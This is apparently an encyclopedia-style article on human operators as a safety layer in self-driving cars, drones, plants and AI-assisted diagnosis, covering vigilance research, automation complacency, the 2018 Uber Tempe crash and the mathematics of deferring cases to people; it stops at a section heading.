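# Human operators as a safety measure in autonomous and AI-assisted systems

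## The operator's role in a safety-critical system

In safety engineering, a human operator is a person who supervises, assists, corrects or replaces a machine while it is in use. Test cars, robotaxis, drones, chemical plants and diagnostic software all have operators, and developers often count on them as a safety measure, expecting them to catch the machine's errors before they do harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. A lot depends on what the person has to do, which varies widely, as the following three invented but ordinary scenes show.

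A safety driver is a trained person who sits at the wheel of a self-driving test vehicle, watches the automation, and corrects it. For example, the car may take a junction correctly for weeks, then begin to turn into the path of a cyclist without warning. The safety driver then has a second or two to see the mistake and brake.

A remote assistant works in an office, perhaps in another city. A robotaxi has stopped behind a large vehicle with flashing lights and sends the assistant a question about whether the vehicle is a school bus. The assistant studies the camera images and answers, and the robotaxi then waits or drives on by itself.

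A radiologist opens a mammogram that a program has already rated incorrectly. Nothing on the screen indicates the error, and the radiologist has forty more images to read before lunch.

### Who watches, who acts, from where, and over how many machines

The engineer Phil Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, separates these jobs by who has to notice the problem. A supervisor must notice it unprompted, while what Koopman calls a decider relies on the machine to notice it and ask for help, and so can do nothing about trouble that the machine has not recognised. By this test, the remote assistant in the scene above does not monitor anything, and so fits the EDPS definition of oversight rather badly.

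A complete description of an operator's job also covers whether the person works the controls or only supplies information and advice, whether they are on site or remote, and whether they look after one machine or many. A remote operator sees and hears only what the data link carries.

| Role | Watches, or answers calls? | Acts, or advises? | Where? | How many machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watches continuously | Acts: steers and brakes | In the vehicle | One |
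| Driver of a car with conditional automation | Answers the car's request to take over | Acts, once in control | In the vehicle | One |
| Remote assistant | Answers the vehicle's questions | Advises; the vehicle drives itself | At a distance | Usually many, through a shared pool of staff |
| Remote driver | Watches continuously while driving | Acts: steers, brakes, accelerates | At a distance | One at a time |
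| Drone pilot | Watches; how closely depends on the drone's autonomy | Acts, or gives the drone instructions | At a distance | One, sometimes several |
| Clinician | Reviews each case | Decides; here the machine advises | Usually on site | One program, many patients |

The table gives the usual arrangement, but real jobs can move between rows. The drone pilot's job is the hardest to place. Someone who flies a drone by hand is effectively a remote driver. But Alexander, Herbert and Kelly argue in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* that as the aircraft does more of the flying, its supervisor comes to resemble a pilot less than the operator of a nuclear or chemical plant, who goes through long quiet periods and then must suddenly act without the understanding or practice needed. They also expect people under pressure to step outside the role the designers gave them.

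The most debated distinction at present is between remote assistants and remote drivers. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a remote assistant can tell the vehicle where to go when it cannot work this out, but does not take over the driving, whereas a remote driver takes over the whole task. According to Koopman, robotaxi companies conclude that assistants have no responsibility for safety. He disagrees because an assistant's answer is only useful if it changes what the vehicle does, and in that case a wrong answer can cause a crash. His essay is partly advocacy, but this argument is hard to refute. How much legal responsibility assistants should bear is a separate question.

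### In the loop, on the loop, and the SAE levels

A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act on a decision until the person has made or approved it, as with the radiologist. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and may step in, as with the safety driver. If the operator does nothing, an in-the-loop system waits, whereas an on-the-loop system keeps going even if it is making a mistake.

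Keeping an operator in the loop is not necessarily the safe arrangement. A robotaxi that waits in a live traffic lane for an operator's answer may not be safe. The EDPS points out that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person approved it.

The driver of a car with conditional automation fits neither phrase, because the driver doesn't approve each decision or have to watch. The vocabulary of SAE International, an engineering standards body, is more helpful here. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The definitions of Levels 2, 3 and 4 specify who must be ready to act.

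At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the person is still the driver. According to the SAE chart reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the driver "must constantly supervise these support features".

At level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. The person may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to take control. An earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), adds that a level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after that request.

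At level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. If the system cannot continue, it must, without help, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop.

These levels describe a system's design, including whose duty it is to watch the road, but they are not evidence that people fulfill it. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so a driver's duty can change during a single trip. Koopman notes that vehicles advertised as level 4 still rely on people: remote staff for decisions, response crews for breakdowns and crashes, and sometimes a human driver during testing.

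### The chain behind every intervention

An intervention is any act by which the operator changes what the machine is doing or about to do, such as stamping on the brake or clicking "not a school bus". To succeed, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it, all before the harm becomes unavoidable. If any step fails or takes too long, the intervention fails, even if the diagnosis was correct.

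The staff of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, built their general method for estimating human error on nearly the same list: detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution. They add a fifth function, coordination between teams, for actions that several groups have to carry out together. Their calculation keeps thinking and time apart. Let *P*<sub>c</sub> be the probability that the person fails at one of the mental or physical steps, and *P*<sub>t</sub> the probability of failure that comes from time, because the time the action requires may exceed the time available. The overall probability of failure is then

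*P*(failure) = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>t</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>c</sub>)

Suppose an operator gets each of the four steps right 95 times in 100, and that the steps fail independently. The probability of getting all four right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81, so *P*<sub>c</sub> is about 0.19. If time also runs out in one case in ten, the overall probability of failure is 1 − (0.90 × 0.81), or about 0.27. Real steps are not independent (a tired operator is worse at all of them), so this calculation is only a sketch, but it shows how an operator who is good at each step can still fail often.

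The NRC method also lists 20 factors that raise or lower the odds of human error. They include fatigue and stress, but the employer or designer has far more control than the operator over others, such as displays, staffing, procedures, training and interruptions.

Human oversight can fail at different points depending on the operator's role. An operator who responds to requests for help relies on the system to detect problems, and may never be called. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers it a flawed assumption that a system will hand over unusual cases, because the system may have no mechanism for requesting help when it is uncertain, or may not detect the problem at all. In a fatal 2016 crash cited by the EDPS, a Tesla on Autopilot could not alert the driver to a white truck crossing the highway because it had not detected the truck against the bright sky.

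Operators can fail to understand a problem even when it is obvious. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose of the aircraft down. EDPS cites limited transparency and inadequate training as reasons the pilots hesitated or struggled to override the system.

For the radiologist, the decision is the step most likely to fail, because a radiologist may favour the program's rating over the evidence of the image, a tendency researchers call automation bias. An operator who overrules the machine and is wrong may also have to answer for it, and EDPS reports that fear of the consequences keeps some people from overruling it at all.

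The operator's time budget is the time between a takeover request, or a visible failure, and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) drew on literature, expert interviews and accident cases from cockpits, ship bridges, road traffic and process plants. They report that in a crisis it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. This figure summarizes experience rather than measured reaction times, and it has little bearing on how fast a driver can brake for an obstacle in plain view. It does suggest that several seconds is very little time for a problem that needs diagnosis.

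### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can make the operator at the end of this chain less effective. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this argument. It focuses on industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who regards people as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, regardless of whether people are good at them. In practice, these are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and both turn out to be harder than the work that was automated.

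Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Bainbridge reports that when an experienced operator changes a plant's output to a new level, it moves there smoothly after a few actions, while under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and therefore more skill than normal operation.

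Operators need knowledge to diagnose the fault, and that knowledge too depends on practice. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge relayed a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Operators who monitor a system lose attention when almost nothing happens, but Bainbridge saw a deeper problem. When a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator's judgement is supposed to add.

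Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because ordinary work gives operators so little practice.

Bainbridge built her argument from other people's studies and plant experience, without running a new experiment. It applies more strongly to some roles in the table than to others. A safety driver who drives home after work keeps at least ordinary driving skill, while a radiologist who always sees the program's rating first gets less practice at reading an image unaided. The argument is still influential. Johnsen and Park build on it, and Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to it in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three domains to find where the ironies persist.

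Bainbridge still favored automation in some cases. She wrote that a plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Manual shutdown is usable where the process can safely run for several minutes while someone diagnoses the problem. By these criteria, a robotaxi's automatic stop is a sensible design, and avoiding a cyclist with two seconds' warning should be a machine's job rather than a safety driver's.

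### Situation awareness

An operator who no longer controls the process loses track of its current state, as well as losing skill and knowledge. Bainbridge noticed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They used this time to form predictions and decisions about what would matter next, which raw readings could not replace. An operator who has to act immediately has no time to do this.

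This is usually called situation awareness. The standard account, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995), divides it into three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The remote assistant in the opening scene perceives a large stationary vehicle with flashing lights, understands that it is a school bus letting children off, and anticipates that a child may run out from behind it. An assistant who only perceived the vehicle might tell the robotaxi to drive round it.

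Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on how much of a situation a person can take in and interpret. These limits make it hard for an operator to join late. A safety driver who has been paying attention already knows about the cyclist at the last corner, while a remote assistant who picks up a call has to work out the whole situation from a few camera images as the vehicle waits. Awareness is also not enough on its own, because an operator may see exactly what is coming and have no control that would stop it.

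### What an assurance case has to cover

Engineers who want to rely on an operator must include that reliance in their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge*, an online collection from the University of York for people who assess robots and autonomous systems, is one guide to this work. Its short entry on operators, *Considering human/machine interactions*, raises three concerns.

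Interactions between people and the machine can themselves create hazards, including interactions with third parties who are not operators but happen to be in the same place. Developers should identify what training people need to deal with the machine safely. They also need to consider handover, the transfer of control between machine and person, and the situation awareness a person needs to take over.

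The entry lists only the hazards and the training as formal objectives. The description beneath them mentions handover as "a particular concern". A developer could therefore meet both objectives and still have given little thought to the handover of control, when several links of the chain come under strain together.

Alexander and colleagues say that if the human is a safety function, somebody has to argue that the function will work reliably. They found that discussions of autonomous systems often ignored or played down this step and offered instead the assurance "It's ok, the operator will prevent that". They advise beginning the analysis without any operator whose only role is safety, and giving people responsibilities only where the need for them is clear.

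## Watching a system that rarely fails

Anyone who relies on an operator to prevent accidents assumes that a person can watch a machine work correctly for hours and still respond within a second or two when it goes wrong. MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, observed that vendors of automated vehicles often make this assumption, although research has shown that people make poor safety drivers. Most of that research tested willing volunteers who had no reason to slack, so hiring more conscientious people would probably not solve the problem.

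### Why attention fades

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes the simplified version of the task he used as a test. Each participant sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move one step every second on a blank clock face. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key.

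Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to about 28% by the end. Researchers call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and most of it occurred within the first hour, well before a shift would normally end.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Some think a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do, so it wanders. Others think sustained watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than people can restore it. People who have seen few signals also want stronger evidence before they report one, which explains part of the decline. For example, a safety driver might see the car edge toward a cyclist and wait a moment longer to be sure.

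### Complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem

Unlike Mackworth's participants, a safety driver has a machine to rely on. Because the machine is usually right, the driver has a reason to check it less. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it has seldom failed.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), reports the classic experiment. Participants in a simple flight simulator kept a target centered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participant then had to catch. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%. When participants had only the gauges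 to watch, they did well in both conditions.

Complacency, at least here, was partly a sensible way of dividing attention. People with three tasks neglected the one that seemed to need them least. In the constant condition, some participants had automation that caught seven faults in eight, while others had automation that caught little more than half, and neither group monitored it well. Constant reliability seems to have been enough to make monitoring poor, which complicates the idea that operators become inattentive because failures are rare.

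A person can also keep looking at the road and still lose track of what is happening. Someone who loses situation awareness because a machine is making the decisions is badly placed to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, and then made it fail. Those who had relied on it most heavily took longer to decide afterwards and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from working on a problem to passively receiving an answer. Loss of skill makes the problem worse, but it happens over months or years, whereas a driver can fall out of the loop in minutes.

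### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with one safety driver. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It reconstructs the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

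| Seconds before impact | The automation | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down at the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar (laser ranging) switches her between "other" and "vehicle"; the software predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
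| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
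| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Steers left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

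The software then deliberately delayed braking. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had the software suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take unusually hard braking. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If hard braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

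The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radar and the Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

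With both kinds of emergency braking disabled, the car relied on the driver to brake in an emergency. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding. To stop before hitting Herzberg, the driver had to be braking hard by about two seconds before impact. At that moment, the driver was looking toward her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been monitoring the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction.

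The operator spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Investigators ruled out fatigue, inexperience and ignorance of the system. She had taken a three-week course that included dummy pedestrians stepping out on a closed track, and she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

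When the driver began training, each Uber test car carried two people, one ready to take over the driving and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber merged the jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet that made the recording easier, and said that the change let it run more test cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. She also no longer had a colleague beside her, who might have seen Herzberg and would certainly have noticed the television show. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a self-driving company controlled by General Motors, used two people per car.

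Uber could have noticed it too. The camera that let investigators measure her glances was already in place before the crash, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed half of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed her recordings. Because the checks were so few and selective, the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was, but finding that many with so little checking gave Uber reason to check more.

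The board identified the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

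The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is a little generous, since streaming a television show at work is a deliberate breach of a rule, unlike failing to notice a pointer jump. But both explanations can be true. Few people would watch television while steering a car through a city by hand. The automation made it possible, and dozens of trips round the same loop must have made it seem safe.

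### Why a better machine can be harder to supervise

It would be natural to think that a test program gets safer as the software improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it may not. They treat the car and the supervisor as one system, in which harm requires the automation to fail and the supervisor to fail to deal with it. Let *f* be the number of dangerous automation failures per mile, and *m* the probability that the supervisor misses or mishandles one. The rate of failures that nobody corrects is then

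*h* = *f* × *m*

Koopman and Osyk argue that *m* rises as *f* falls, because a supervisor who almost never sees a failure is less ready for the next one. If *m* were constant, a better machine would always make the test safer, but with *m* rising it may not. The following hypothetical values show what can happen.

| Automation failures (assumed) | Share the supervisor misses (assumed) | Uncorrected failures |
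|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | All of them | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |

From the top row to the middle row, the machine becomes 100 times better, but the result becomes five times worse because the supervisor's miss rate rises 500-fold. In the bottom row, the machine is so good that the result would be no worse than in the top row even if the supervisor were asleep. The danger lies in between, where the machine still needs a supervisor but the supervisor has little to do.

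Koopman describes how supervision changes as automation fails less often. Automation that starts to run off the road every few seconds should not be on a public road. When failures are moderately frequent, the supervisor expects another one soon and stays alert, so the main risks are a wrong response and eventual fatigue. When failures become infrequent, the supervisor's attention drifts, which Koopman calls the "valley of degraded supervision". The car leaves this valley only when its failures are very rare and it detects most of them early enough to warn the driver. The final stage is automation that essentially never fails, with a supervisor on board in case this turns out to be untrue.

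The direction of the effect has decent support. The NTSB reviewed the research after the Tempe crash and concluded that people detect automation failures less well when failures are rare. There is similar evidence from visual search, the task of a baggage screener. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

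The steepness of the curve is conjecture, and Koopman drew his own curves from hypothetical data. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so the number of missed targets per thousand displays fell from 35 to 3. This fits the pattern of the formula, but without the reversal in which a better machine makes things worse. That reversal requires the miss rate to rise faster than the failure rate falls, and none of the experiments described here shows this.

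The worked example also overstates how well the supervisor performs at the start. A miss rate of one in 10,000 is far better than anything Mackworth or Parasuraman measured, although a swerving car is much easier to notice than a pointer that jumps twice. If the supervisor missed one failure in 100 from the beginning, the first row would give one uncorrected failure per 10,000 miles, and moving to the second row would make the test 20 times safer, even with the supervisor missing 5% by then. The reversal depends on the supervisor catching almost every failure when failures are common and missing a much larger share when they are rare.

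Measuring how well operators catch rare failures would be very hard. If a car averages 30 mph and fails once every 10,000 miles, it fails about once every 333 hours, so observing 100 failures would take more than 33,000 hours of supervised driving. Laboratory participants see several failures in an hour, and nobody knows how well their results apply to someone who sees one or two in a year.

The strong claim, that improvement makes testing more dangerous, is therefore not established, but a developer has to rule it out. Even if only the weaker claim holds, developers cannot assume that a supervisor's record with last year's clumsy software applies to a smoother version, and they should tighten supervision as the software matures, at least until it approaches the safety of an ordinary driver. Uber instead loosened supervision as its software matured. For a credible safety case, Koopman and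 Osyk ask for evidence that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and manages failures adequately, and that the pattern of failures is one a person can supervise.

An alert operator can still respond badly. In one case from Uber's earlier records, a driver who took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane steered into a parked car.

### Testing the countermeasures

**Gaze monitoring.** After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat has looked away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. How much the chime would have helped in Tempe depends on its delay. The driver's last look down began about six seconds before impact, and she had to be braking by about two seconds before impact. A chime after two seconds would have left her two seconds to look up, understand and brake, while a chime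 after four seconds would have left her no time. A chime with a delay of three seconds or less would also have sounded earlier, because seven of her glances in the final three minutes lasted at least three seconds. The report might have been more useful than the chime if a supervisor had read one after an earlier shift.

A camera can detect where a driver is looking, which is only part of attention. Trent Victor, Emma Tivesten and colleagues tested drivers' attention on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Drivers supervised a car whose automation worked extremely well for about 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 (28%) crashed while looking at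 the object, including some who had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

These drivers saw the obstacle and apparently expected the car to deal with it. A gaze camera would have classified them as attentive. The experiment used ordinary drivers, and trained safety drivers, whose job is to distrust the car, might do better. Still, this is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that eye tracking proves a person is supervising the system.

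Drivers also adapt to being monitored. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 on volunteers who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They quickly learned to nudge the steering wheel when the car reminded them, before the warnings escalated. The institute cautioned that this did not necessarily mean they were paying closer attention to the road. Monitoring gaze or hands is therefore a good way to catch a driver who has plainly stopped watching, as in Tempe, but a much less reliable way to tell whether a driver is ready to act.

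**A second crew member.** If two people each miss 5% of failures, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25%. The rate in the middle row of the table above then falls from one uncorrected failure per 200,000 miles to one per 4 million. This is the best case, because two people in the same car on the same dull road tend to lose interest together, and each may assume the other is watching. Unless the car has dual controls, the person in the passenger seat must also warn the driver, and the warning may come too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

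The NTSB also says that a second person in the car can serve as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. This may be worth more than having another person watch the road, since it is harder to hide a television show from a colleague in the next seat than from a camera that nobody checks. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car, with the passenger handling the tablet and acting as a backup monitor.

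**Shift limits.** Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Shorter shifts are a reasonable way to limit tiredness, but most of the decline that Mackworth measured came within the first hour, and the Tempe driver had been driving for about 45 minutes. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented the decline. With two trained people in the car, a company could approximate this by having them swap seats often, though it would have to stop the car each time.

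**Planted faults.** Airport screening systems sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag, to keep screeners expecting one. The harm in the formula depends only on real failures, but the supervisor's miss rate depends on all the failures the supervisor encounters, including planted ones. Planting faults could therefore, in principle, keep *m* low while *f* goes on falling. Parasuraman's participants did well when reliability varied, which also suggests that this could work.

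On a public road, though, planting a convincing fault would be dangerous; a company cannot have a car pretend to steer at a cyclist. It can do this on a closed course or in a simulator, but it would have to repeat the exercise, because drivers presumably stop expecting trouble after weeks of uneventful driving. On the road, it could plant something harmless, such as a light the driver must respond to, but that would only test whether the driver watches the light. It is an open question whether planted faults improve safety drivers' responses to real ones.

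Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking from 25 mph stops in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph. A lower speed helps even when the driver reacts slowly, so it is more dependable than any measure aimed at the driver's attention. The same is true of the Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber began leaving on after moving its own radars to a different frequency.

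SAE International's standard J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, calls the safety driver an "in-vehicle fallback test driver" and gives guidance on training such drivers and conducting tests. The standard is voluntary, and following it shows that a company has prepared its drivers. Uber could have said the same of its driver in Tempe, but it lacked evidence of how she behaved after training. NTSB recommended that the federal regulator require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads, and said the regulator should judge whether their plans include adequate monitoring of drivers' engagement. It also wanted Arizona to require a plan for managing inattentive drivers before allowing tests.

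Uber made these changes at about the same time, along with new software and a new safety department, and then drove slowly around a small loop, so no one could tell from its later record which measure worked.

### When the car hurts its supervisor

In 2026 reporters drew attention to the risk that autonomous cars can injure the operators monitoring them. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. Another had a hand caught by the steering wheel when the car unexpectedly reversed. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes 11 of the 2025 injuries to Transdev, the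 contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo.

Both articles rely on TechCrunch's reading of US workplace-safety records. They give no mileage or hours worked, so readers cannot calculate an injury rate or compare it with that of, say, delivery drivers. Not every hard stop was a fault, since the car is supposed to brake for children in the road.

The false alarms are more troubling. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that as of July 2026 their cars were still braking too hard after detecting things that were not there. Uber's engineers were trying to prevent this behavior when they suppressed emergency braking. Letting a car brake for every possible obstacle may injure the driver, but delaying the braking means relying on the driver to protect everyone outside. The posture that keeps drivers ready also adds to their risk of injury, since Uber's drivers had to hover their hands above the steering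 wheel, where it can catch them if it spins without warning.

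## How a system decides to call for a person

The driver of a level 3 car and the remote assistant of a robotaxi do not have to watch for trouble, so they avoid the boredom that erodes a safety driver's attention. They depend on the trigger, the condition under which the machine calls them. If the trigger does not fire, the person's alertness and skill make no difference.

### What sets off a call

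Leaving the operational design domain is the easiest trigger to specify. If engineers designed a car for motorways in dry weather, the car can check its map position and rain sensor against those limits and request a takeover when it is about to cross one. It can anticipate a motorway exit minutes ahead, but may have almost no warning of a bank of fog. Some limits have no sensor, so a car cannot easily tell, for example, whether the roadworks ahead are of a kind its designers had in mind.

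A system can also call for a person when it detects a fault, such as a camera that stops sending images. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, any mammogram that the software failed to process went to radiologists for ordinary reading. Fault detection catches broken parts, but it can miss wrong answers from parts that are working as designed. Uber's radar in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg from about 350 feet away.

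Disagreement between two sensors, two models, or a model and a person is a better clue to that sort of error. Uber's software kept switching Herzberg between categories, and a rule that alerted the driver to such switching could have given the driver several seconds' warning. Nobody knows how often the same rule would have triggered false alarms for objects such as bushes or parked vans.

Finally, a fixed rule can send certain cases to a person every time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one in ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, where two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram the AI scored above a preset level went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Fixed rules also send easy cases to a person, but they are simple to check.

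Theorists have studied low confidence more than any other trigger, because it raises the question of how uncertain a system should be before it interrupts someone.

### The mathematics of deferral

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. The mathematics began with machines that read printed characters, some of which were too smudged to identify. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) treated the decision to reject a character as a problem of minimizing expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

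Let *p* be the probability that the machine's preferred answer is right, and *c* the cost of passing the case on, measured in units of one error. If the machine answers, its expected cost is 1 − *p*. If it passes the case on, the cost is *c*. Chow's rule is to pass the case on when

1 − *p* > *c*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, positive and negative, and *c* = 0.2. The machine answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and gives no answer if it is in between.

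Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejected case, whatever happens to it afterwards. A person who takes the case may also get it wrong, so the price of deferral has to include the person's error rate, which *h* now stands for. The machine should defer when

1 − *p* > *h* + *c*

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved the equivalent result for a fast model backed up by a slower one. The fast model should hand over when the slower one is more likely to be right by a margin greater than the penalty set for using it. They note that a human expert can take the place of the slower model.

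Suppose that the machine has a 0.93 probability of being right (*p*), the person has a 0.04 probability of being wrong (*h*), and each call counts as 0.02 of an error (*c*), so fifty calls are as bad as one error. These values are all assumed. The machine's expected error is 0.07 if it decides alone, while calling the person gives a total of 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the machine calls. Over 1,000 such cases, the machine alone would make 70 errors. The person would make 40, and the calls would count as another 20, which is a net reduction equivalent to ten errors. If *h* were 0.06, the total for calling would be 0.08, and the machine should keep the case. If the person is no more accurate than the machine, the machine should never call, even if *c* is zero.

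The formula treats all errors as equal, but a missed cancer and a needless recall are not equally serious. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the rule without this restriction. The system defers when the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least *c*, and the designer sets the loss for each kind of error.

### Getting *p* and *h* right

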